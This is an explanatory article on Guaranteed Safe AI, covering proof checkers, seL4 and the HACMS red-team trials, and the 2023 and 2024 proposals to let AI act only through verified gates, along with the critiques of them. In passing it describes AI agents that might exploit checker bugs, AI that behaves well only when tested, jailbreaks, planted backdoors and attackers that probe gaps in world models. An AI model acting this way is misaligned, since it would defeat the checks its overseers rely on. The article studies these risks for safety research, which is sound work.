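# Guaranteed Safe AI: proposals to permit AI actions only when they are proved safe

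## Machine-checked proof and the 2023 proposal to put it between AI and the world

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act, or go into service at all, only with a checkable mathematical guarantee that its effects will stay within agreed limits. The proposals build on the interlock, a safety device that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, US rules require every microwave oven to have two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door, according to the Food and Drug Administration's *Microwave Ovens*.

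The oven's interlock needs only a switch because the danger is always the same and closing the door always removes it. A capable AI system's possible actions are far more varied, such as running a program or having a laboratory make a molecule, and no switch can detect which ones are harmless. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore replaces the switch's measurement with a proof. Each action comes with a mathematical argument that it will keep to a written rule, and the interlock allows the action only if the argument is valid.

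### Why the proof can come from anyone

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. An engineer describes the system and the requirement in a logical language. The proof is a list of statements ending with the requirement, and each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small trusted program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The proof covers every input that the requirement covers, including the odd ones an attacker would pick, whereas testing covers only a sample of the inputs a program may meet.

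Finding such a list is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Even if each symbol could take only two values, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, candidate proofs 100 symbols long. In *Provably safe systems*, which set out the idea of proof-checking safeguards for AI, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) note that splitting a proof into two halves and searching for each separately cuts this to 2 × 2^50, or about 2 × 10^15. They expected language models to be good at suggesting where to split. Checking a proof is easier, since the time it takes grows only in proportion to the proof's length. They cite a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics.

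This asymmetry is useful when nobody trusts the prover, because an invalid step fails the check regardless of who wrote it or why. In later comments on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro described an extreme case in which an untrusted AI in an untrusted data centre in an untrusted country returns an answer with a proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. In his example, the recipient can rely on the answer once the proof passes. The recipient need not trust Lean's own checker either. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), points out that anyone can export a proof and run it through an outside checker, or write a new checker.

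People still have to get two things right, the checker and the statement. A large trial of both came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as 17 million lines of Lean. One independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also put the statement of the hypothesis in its own file and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

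Checkers have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in newly found errors in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. It also describes a worry that an AI agent told to prove something might exploit such an error instead. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers that passed the Riemann proof, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Developers have responded by writing more independent checkers (there were 36 by December), including some that come with a proof of their own correctness. The worry is still fair, because the prover's motives matter unless the checker can withstand a prover that is looking for its faults, which mathematicians seldom needed a checker to do.

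### Kernels and helicopters

In the 1990s, computer scientists used the same asymmetry to guard against untrusted code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presented proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a proof that running it meets a stated specification. The technique was meant for operating systems that have to run code from strangers.

Necula describes the procedure in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. A simple routine then turns any program into a logical formula stating what must hold at each instruction. For an instruction that reads from an address, the formula includes the condition that the program is allowed to read that address. If the formula has a proof, the program is safe. The producer finds the proof and sends it with the code.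 The recipient recomputes the formula from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and can then run the program any number of times without checking again. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The trusted part of such a system is bigger than MetaMath's 300 lines. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* puts it at just under 2,700 lines for one design, which is still short enough for a careful person to read.

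The early examples were small, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) verified a much larger one, seL4, a microkernel, meaning the core of an operating system that must run with full privileges. After years of expert work, they proved that its C code always follows its specification, which to their knowledge no one had done for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows, but it depends on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the model predicts, about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM chips) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The guarantee that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing.

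DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid people to attack systems built this way. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme worked on quadcopters, helicopters and cars. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the programme began by giving a "red team" of professional penetration testers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, instruct it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

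The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it was free of memory errors, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any proper command reaching the aircraft would eventually get to the motors. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in. For the next, harder round, the mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for an unverified Linux system with a camera application. The red team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, got a similar setup. The red team could not get out of the partition on either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from on board while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

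In the last phase, both aircraft received a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides all other software to keep the vehicle inside a set area. This is still the same kind of interlock as the oven's, because it measures a position. The proof covers the monitor's own code.

HACMS is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The programme assumed correct hardware and ruled out physical attacks, and the proofs don't stop an enemy from jamming the radio. Six weeks of human effort is also much less than a superintelligent attacker could bring. Where other verified software has gone wrong, the errors were in what the proofs assumed. Fisher and colleagues report that the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware.

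### The 2023 proposal

Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They proposed extending this style of engineering to anything that a hostile AI, or a person using one, could use to cause a catastrophe. An AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the proof belongs at the point where those computations control equipment.

The basic component is proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing it into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge the software needs, writing the specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code does. Machine learning already outperformed people at discovery in many fields. Humans remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. AI does the coding and proving, because people can do these to the required standard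 only with enormous effort, as in the paper's example, seL4. Humans also keep control of the proof checker. They would then need to understand the specification and a few hundred lines of checker, but would not need to read the code or its proof.

This approach depends heavily on the specification. The paper concedes that requirements like not driving humanity extinct are hard to formalise, and suggests starting with easier ones, such as preventing anyone without valid credentials from getting into a computer.

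Verified software gives little protection if an attacker can run other software instead, so the proposal also covers hardware. A compliant chip would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the chip's specification. The paper uses the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal rule before permitting a physical action. The rule might require a cryptographic signature or a proof of the kind used in proof-carrying code. Provable meta-contracts govern how people may create or amend contracts. A meta-contract could set a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to respect local law.

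A DNA synthesis machine shows the layers together. Today, Omohundro observes, such machines let anybody make anything. Combining the 2023 paper with these later comments gives a machine that would work roughly as follows:

- A biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences and signs it.
- An order arrives, perhaps from an AI. A provable contract in the machine's controller verifies the signature and looks for the ordered sequence on the list, and synthesis starts only if it is there.
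- The controller runs only proof-carrying code, so a malicious update without a valid proof never loads.
- A meta-contract fixes who may add a sequence to the list, and by what vote.
- Sensors watch for tampering and erase the controller's cryptographic keys if they detect any.

This design requires a proof only that no order can reach the synthesiser without going through the lookup. The board judges by ordinary means whether a sequence is harmless, and looking it up in a list takes almost no mathematics. Omohundro has insisted on this reading against critics who took the paper to promise proofs about biology. The critics had some reason to read it that way, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would not synthesize designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". The list also blocks every harmless sequence that the board has not yet considered.

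Much of the hardware layer did not exist in 2023. The paper's list of open problems includes a formal framework for compliant hardware, provable detection of tampering, and sensors with trustworthy readings.

### From trained networks to verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, a view they called controversial. They thought the inner workings of a language model were far too messy to verify, and that little would be lost by deploying something other than a network. A network's advantage is in learning. Its output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so training can improve it in small steps, whereas a search through possible programs has to jump between unrelated alternatives. Once training is over, a network is one of several ways to run a large parallel computation.

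They saw two ways to turn what a neural network has learned into code that people can verify. In the first, a language model could write the code directly, much as a physicist who can catch a ball can also write down the equations of its flight. They acknowledged that a model may need human-level intelligence to turn all of its own tacit skill into explicit code, in which case the method would become available only after the dangerous system already existed.

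The other route gives the job to a second AI with full access to the first one's network. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a toy example he had worked on with Ziming Liu. They trained a small network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to extract the network's learned algorithm as Python code. They then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

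Anyone can specify addition in one line and program it by hand, so the example shows only that the steps can be combined. The approach works for large models only if their abilities also reduce to something compact. Tegmark believes that the vast majority of a language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers can separate out the small part that encodes algorithms. If skills and facts are mixed throughout the model, there is no small program to extract, and the approach fails for the systems that prompted the proposal.

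Requiring proof also complicates training. In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a network has to be run during training, before anybody has proved anything about it, and hardware restricted to proven code would seem to forbid this. Perhaps the training software could carry a proof that nothing leaves the training run without passing the safety check. McCluskey did not rule this out, but he noted that developers could then no longer experiment with a rejected network to learn why it had failed.

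The 2023 paper also describes a less demanding arrangement, in which an inscrutable AI is left unchanged but must supply a proof for each action it recommends. An interlock between the AI and the equipment checks the proof, so it doesn't matter how the AI came up with the action. Omohundro has since emphasized this approach, agreeing that directly verifying transformers, the networks behind language models, is unlikely to be practical.

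### Is it the only path?

In the paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call the approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas). Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem. For standard first-order logic, the theorem is that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every structure in which all the axioms hold. A statement without a proof is therefore false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

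For a finite machine with a complete description this is correct, and showing it doesn't require Gödel's work. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a finite search can follow every transition from the starting state under every possible input. Any path it finds to a forbidden state is an attack, and if it finds none, the completed search proves that the machine can't reach one.

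But the search may take too long to finish. A system with 300 bits has about 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves a general limit: no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. Even with finite hardware the task is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. A safe system can therefore have a proof that nobody will ever find, and a failed search for a proof is not evidence of an attack.

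Limits like these apply to methods that must work for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point about a related result, Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a procedure that decides such questions for arbitrary programs, but engineers need proofs only about particular ones. They can also choose programs that are easy to prove things about. Omohundro's example is a search that might run for an unpredictable time. If the search has a time limit and a safe fallback, it is simple to prove how long it can take.

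A violation may also exist without anyone ever finding it. No one can prove that a stranger cannot open a lock with a 256-bit key, because the stranger might guess the key. But there are about 10^77 possible keys, and a cleverer guesser does no better unless the lock has some further weakness. This kind of security depends on how much computation an attack requires, and even that has not been proved. Cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and, as Omohundro acknowledges, they add this assumption to their axioms.

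The problem is worse when the axioms have to describe physical things. Suppose the axioms for the DNA machine fully describe its controller but omit that a certain valve stays shut without current. There is then a model, in Gödel's sense, in which the valve opens by itself, so the safety property can't be proved. No attacker can exploit this, because physics rules that model out. An engineer would add an axiom about valves, and the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the engineer's knowledge of valves. A false axiom, by contrast, is dangerous because the proof may succeed and the attack may still work. Omohundro grants that false axioms invalidate whatever depends on them, and advises keeping unproven assumptions few and testing them in many settings.

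Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path also requires ruling out the alternatives. They cite a result that any training which weakens bad behaviour in a language model without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. This is a reason not to rely on training alone, but it does not show that nothing short of proof could reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

Omohundro later complained that people had read the implication backwards. He meant that any system that guarantees a safety property has a formal proof of it, and that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. The second claim is an engineering judgement and does not depend on Gödel's work. The first round of HACMS supports it, since the red team found serious holes in every vehicle. McCluskey gave the strategy something like a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world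 coordinated to require it, but wrote in the Bayesian Investor review that the "only path" section "goes a bit too far". People will seldom ask for exactly the properties they need. If they ask for too much, they can't tell from a missing proof whether the system is dangerous, and if they ask for too little, the system can harm them even with a proof.

The theorem therefore does not support the claim in the paper's subtitle, but there is a good case for designing critical systems so that short proofs about them exist, and for writing out every physical premise those proofs rely on. The 2023 paper offers little on these premises beyond a list of research problems. A framework proposed a year later put them in a separate component, the world model, alongside a safety specification and a verifier.

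## The 2024 framework: world model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper that set out this framework and gave the approach its name. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. The project began at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where David Dalrymple, Tegmark and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell noticed how similar their research plans were. The most practical proofs in the 2023 paper are about equipment, for example that a DNA machine never skips its lookup, while the 2024 framework aims at proofs about consequences, such as whether anyone is harmed.

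### Why testing is not enough

Developers mostly check AI models by testing them, often with red teams. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

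Tests can still provide an estimate of the failure rate. If a car drives a million miles and the test driver never has to intervene, the authors conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a rough inference, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The estimate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

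This assumption is even harder to rely on with a capable AI system. The system might recognise a test and behave well only there, and the use of powerful AI will create situations that no tester has seen. For the more dangerous systems, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for guarantees based on an explicit model of the world, with testing as one layer of defence among several. They admit that this approach still relies on assumptions, but it writes them down so that other people can challenge them.

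### The definition

A guaranteed safe (GS) AI system is an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

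Under the definition, the specification should also encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

An appendix defines the framework formally. A is the set of possible actions, S the set of world states and O the set of observations. Δ denotes the probability distributions over a set, and P denotes its subsets.

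- A policy, π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), describes the AI's behaviour. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action.
- A world model, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A safety specification, ψ, gives each pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
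- A verifier, V, computes or estimates that score and returns a set of values, for example an interval.

A GS AI system is then a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ in which V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For example, if ψ is the probability of a year without a collision, the permissible set might be all values above 0.999999.

No symbol in the tuple stands for the actual world. The verifier works only with the policy and the model, and the framework connects the model to reality through the informal condition that it cover every relevant effect. No proof can establish that condition, because it compares a mathematical model with the actual world.

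### A car on ice

A braking car illustrates why this matters (the example is not from the paper). The car travels at v = 20 m/s, takes t = 0.5 s to react and then slows at a rate a. It covers vt metres before braking and another v²/2a while braking. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle, so the verifier lets it proceed only if the gap ahead exceeds vt + v²/2a. If a is 8 m/s² in the world model, the required gap is 10 + 25 = 35 m. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and is correct.

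On ice, the brakes slow the car at only 2 m/s², and stopping takes 10 + 100 = 110 m. A car 36 m behind a stationary lorry still passes the check but hits the lorry at about 17 m/s. The proof remains valid because it assumes there is no ice.

The designer can repair the model with nondeterminism, which means modelling something as a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Braking may now take any value from 2 to 8 m/s², and the guarantee must hold for all of them. The car is safe on both surfaces, but it always needs a 110 m gap, even on a dry road. To use a 35 m gap, it would have to slow to about 11 m/s. Probabilities would allow a compromise, but someone would have to know how common ice is. If one stop in 10,000 happens on ice, a 35 m gap is enough for a tolerated risk of one in 1,000 per stop, but far too short for one in a million.

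Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the model while the system runs. Their sketch of an autonomous car includes monitors that detect when the model's assumptions no longer hold, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. The backup has to bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. It also has to act early, so a monitor that detects ice only when the wheels begin to slip, 36 m from the lorry, is no use. The car would do better to use a thermometer and assume there is ice whenever the temperature is near freezing. The guarantee would then depend on the thermometer and on the road being free of oil.

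### Grading the components

The paper grades versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they could be built. Each component has its own scale, so level 3 for one does not correspond to level 3 for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
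| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, as a black-box AI interprets it | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
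| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered |
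| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

The authors place existing research programmes along each scale and sort them into those that count as GS AI, those that might and those that don't. They name a minimum level only for verifiers. For world models, the definition excludes level 0 and leaves level 1 doubtful. A level 1 model is a black-box simulator, which has the right mathematical form, but nobody can inspect it to see whether it covers every relevant effect.

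### World models, and the people in them

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the environment, as they have done for aircraft controllers. Nobody can do this for an economy, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of the modelling. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, meaning code that includes chance events, for experts to read. If they audit all of the code, the model reaches level 3. Alternatively, a neural network could learn a range of theories from data, each weighted by how well the evidence supports it. This would address a common fault of machine learning systems, which tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

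At Level 4, the world model is a sound abstraction of physics, which means a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed one can do. Whatever is safe in the simple model is therefore safe in the detailed one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that current physics is accurate enough within known limits (quantum gravity, for example, makes no difference to today's AI systems), and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. The paper concedes that the computation would be immense.

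Level 5, the top level, has no world model because it is for claims that hold in every possible world, for example that a program sorts any list correctly. These claims cannot establish whether a car will stop. A designer can mix levels within one system, and the paper suggests level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for social phenomena.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. A model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would amount to an artificial general intelligence. The paper therefore proposes a world model that gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. For example, a model of a street might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, without estimating which direction is likely.

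This removes the need for a model of human psychology, but it makes the system less useful. The guarantee protects a child who runs out from behind a parked van only if the set includes that possibility, and including it for every parked van will make the car crawl. The method looks least promising for systems that talk, because hardly any sentence is provably harmless if a listener may respond to it in any way at all.

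### When the model is wrong

Critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" responds in part by including uncertainty about the world model in the calculation. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification over n steps. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

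For ε = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 0.99 over 10,000 steps (about three hours at one step per second) but only 0.37 over a million (about twelve days). This lower bound does not predict a disaster, since a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm, but 0.37 is a weak guarantee.

The paper suggests deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter periods are easier to verify, and people can correct the model during each pause. But if nobody corrects it, the risk builds up over many short deployments just as it would over a single long one.

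A bigger difficulty is that no proof supplies ε. Somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens, so the estimate has the same weaknesses as any other test. An estimate of one in a million may be right for ordinary traffic but badly wrong on the first icy night. An attacker who knows where the model fails can also steer the system into those situations, where ε is no longer small.

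### Specifications

A safety specification resembles the reward function that developers use in training, but it must be possible to satisfy completely. Meeting the specification removes the incentive to keep optimizing that an AI system has when it can always get more reward. Specifications can also cover things that rewards typically cannot express, such as what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

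At levels 1 and 2, people or a black-box AI make the judgement, so a verifier has no formula to prove anything about. Proof becomes possible at level 3, which covers narrow rules that somebody can write down, such as the login and DNA-synthesis rules from the 2023 proposal. At level 4, the rule might be to avoid pedestrians, with a neural network deciding what counts as a pedestrian. The proof then covers whatever the network recognises as one.

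Designers can sometimes avoid concepts that are hard to define by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a one-line rule that a car must not touch any solid object avoids the need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do.

No such shortcut is obvious for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what harm is. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm may work until a capable system starts optimising for it, after which the proxy tends to stop tracking actual harm.

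Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety require formalising what people want, and that AI can help by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Both points are fair, but proof adds a risk: a certificate can be valid even when the specification is wrong, and people may trust it more than they would trust a test result.

### Verifiers

Levels 1 to 5 of the verifier scale are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, which can find failures but give no upper bound on those they miss. The searches at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input, but if someone stops one after a week, there is no way to tell how much is left. Level 8 adds a formula for estimating what remains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says strong guarantees need level 8 or above because a finite amount of work produces a number with a known meaning only at those levels.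 Even then, an attacker would look for inputs that the search had not reached.

A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability under the world model never exceeds it. If the true probability is two in a million, the verifier may report five in a million but never one in a million. A formal proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the bound is zero. Level 10 requires a proof that people can read for themselves. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" doesn't consider this necessary for formal proofs, since people can rely on a small proof checker instead.

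The definition of GS AI is more lenient than this threshold. It accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide, so a system can qualify even if nobody knows how far its current estimate is from the truth.

Strong verification was very expensive in 2024 because even simple properties of software required highly specialised experts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested that an AI could be trained to do most of this work at little risk if it interacted only with a theorem prover and learned only mathematics and computer science. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Producing proofs now looks like much less of an obstacle, although this progress does not make a world model true.

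### Any AI behind the gate

The framework doesn't prescribe how the AI is built. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected verified code to replace neural networks in powerful deployed systems, but the 2024 paper keeps this only as a complementary option. If the verifier can show that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody understands how the AI works. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, describe the result as a gate. The AI proposes an action, which takes effect only if the verifier finds that the chance of harm is below a set threshold. (ARIA's original plan called such a system a gatekeeper.) The gate restricts what may pass through the AI's channels to the outside world, whereas older proposals for "boxing" an AI restricted the channels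 themselves, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions.

Another advantage of keeping the world model separate from the AI is that it may be easier to write a readable model of a domain than to make a skilled AI readable. The authors use chess as an example, since its rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They say that only experience will show in which domains this is true. Chess suits the argument because its rules completely describe the game.

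### Bridges, aircraft and the burden of proof

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to show that AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. Society would set the standard as a risk curve, which states how many harmful events of each size society will tolerate per year. Ammann argued in the interview that the public should debate both the specification and this threshold, so that the decision doesn't rest with one research team that thinks "I guess it's safe enough".

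The paper uses bridges as its model for this progress. It states that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Both figures are rough. The first compares the number of bridges that fell each year, about forty, with the number built, which is not the share of new bridges that fell within ten years. The second comes from 25 years of records at one US transport department, which show about one failure a year for every 4,700 bridges. That is 0.2% per decade, and 0.4% is near the top of the margin of error. Those records show no significant benefit from later changes in design rules, though the worst old bridges had presumably fallen long before. Bridges have become much safer, but these figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to theory.

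A guarantee relative to a model applies only when the model's assumptions hold. Ammann gave the example of a bridge with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in ten years, provided that its load stays under three tons. The recorded failure rate for bridges is about 2,000 times higher. Both numbers can be right, because the recorded rate includes failures caused by floods, ship collisions and overloaded lorries, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

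The comparison with engineering holds for how assumptions are stated. When engineers state a load limit, everyone can see what the guarantee depends on, and a regulator can dispute it. The comparison also holds fairly well for AI that controls equipment in a known environment. Goldhaber spoke of guarantees for an AI system "in a specific narrow area", such as power infrastructure.

The comparison with engineering is much weaker for general-purpose AI. An attacker, or a capable AI with bad aims, may search for exactly the case that the model leaves out, a problem engineers don't face when they model a river's effect on a bridge. Engineers can also check their predictions against thousands of similar bridges, but there will be no comparable record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Aircraft designers do face changing conditions, but people will change their behaviour in response to AI, while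 the air doesn't behave differently because a new aircraft has entered service.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes "Guaranteed safety by design" among the ways to build trustworthy systems. The entry cites the 2024 paper and lists world models with formal guarantees, systems assembled from smaller verified components, and the extraction of verified code from trained models.

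The document recognises the approach but does not endorse it independently, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark sat on the eight-member committee that drafted it. Participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several governments did have the chance to comment. Song and colleagues write that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, but that further work may make such assurances practical. They add that developers could meanwhile apply the guarantees to some modules of a system, which would leave less for people to control.

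## The dispute over feasibility since 2024

Critics of the 2024 framework doubt that anyone can write a world model and a safety specification good enough to make its proofs useful. They seldom deny that the proofs would be valid.

### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson made this case at length in August 2024, in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs work on systems of symbols whose rules are complete, Dickson argued, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rules of this kind. The essay lists five limitations to expect in the near term:

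- Nobody will get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best there will be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour, over short periods.
- Nobody will get strong proofs about threats that are hard to model, which include most or all of the worst ones.
- For most threats, nobody will have the detailed data on initial conditions that such proofs need.
- AI will give major help with these problems only once it is superintelligent, if at all.
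- Checking a guarantee about a deployed machine will take intensive and continuous physical inspection.

Dickson illustrates what formal verification does today with the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

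Biology is much harder. Dickson thinks predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

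Whether this matters for a DNA synthesis machine depends on what someone wants to prove about it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two tasks. The first is to build a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Like the 2023 design, it only has to look up each order in a list, so the proof needs no biology. But this list contains banned sequences, so the machine will still make a harmful one that nobody has listed. The second task is to verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. This requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Dickson's objection applies in full. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

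Omohundro replied in the comments that known physics supplies the rules except in extreme conditions, and that engineers have design rules grounded in it. He also denied that a proof needs a simulation. His example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, which obeys m·d²x/dt² = −kx. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², is constant, so the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

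The spring example fairly answers the claim that guarantees about physical things can only cover short periods. But it works because springs have a simple conserved quantity, and nobody knows of a conserved quantity that would bound what a virus does to an immune system. Another commenter doubted that engineering follows from physics as reliably as Omohundro suggests, arguing that a person who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on approximations that experiments have confirmed in particular settings, and an attacker may find a setting where they haven't been confirmed. Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove things about. This helps with locks and controllers but not with the human body, which engineers can't redesign.

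Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Such a model needs only a range for each initial condition.

Ammann applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one would show that no pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein can let the virus into a cell. With, say, 30 viral proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 90,000 pairs, each needing a model of only a tiny patch of membrane. Ammann accepts that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

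This is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, but the test as described is not yet sound. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that included only the proteins could wrongly classify them as safe. Other sequences can do harm without a virus entering a cell, for example by encoding a toxin that acts from outside. A cautious model is safe only if it includes every route to harm, which requires somebody to know them all.

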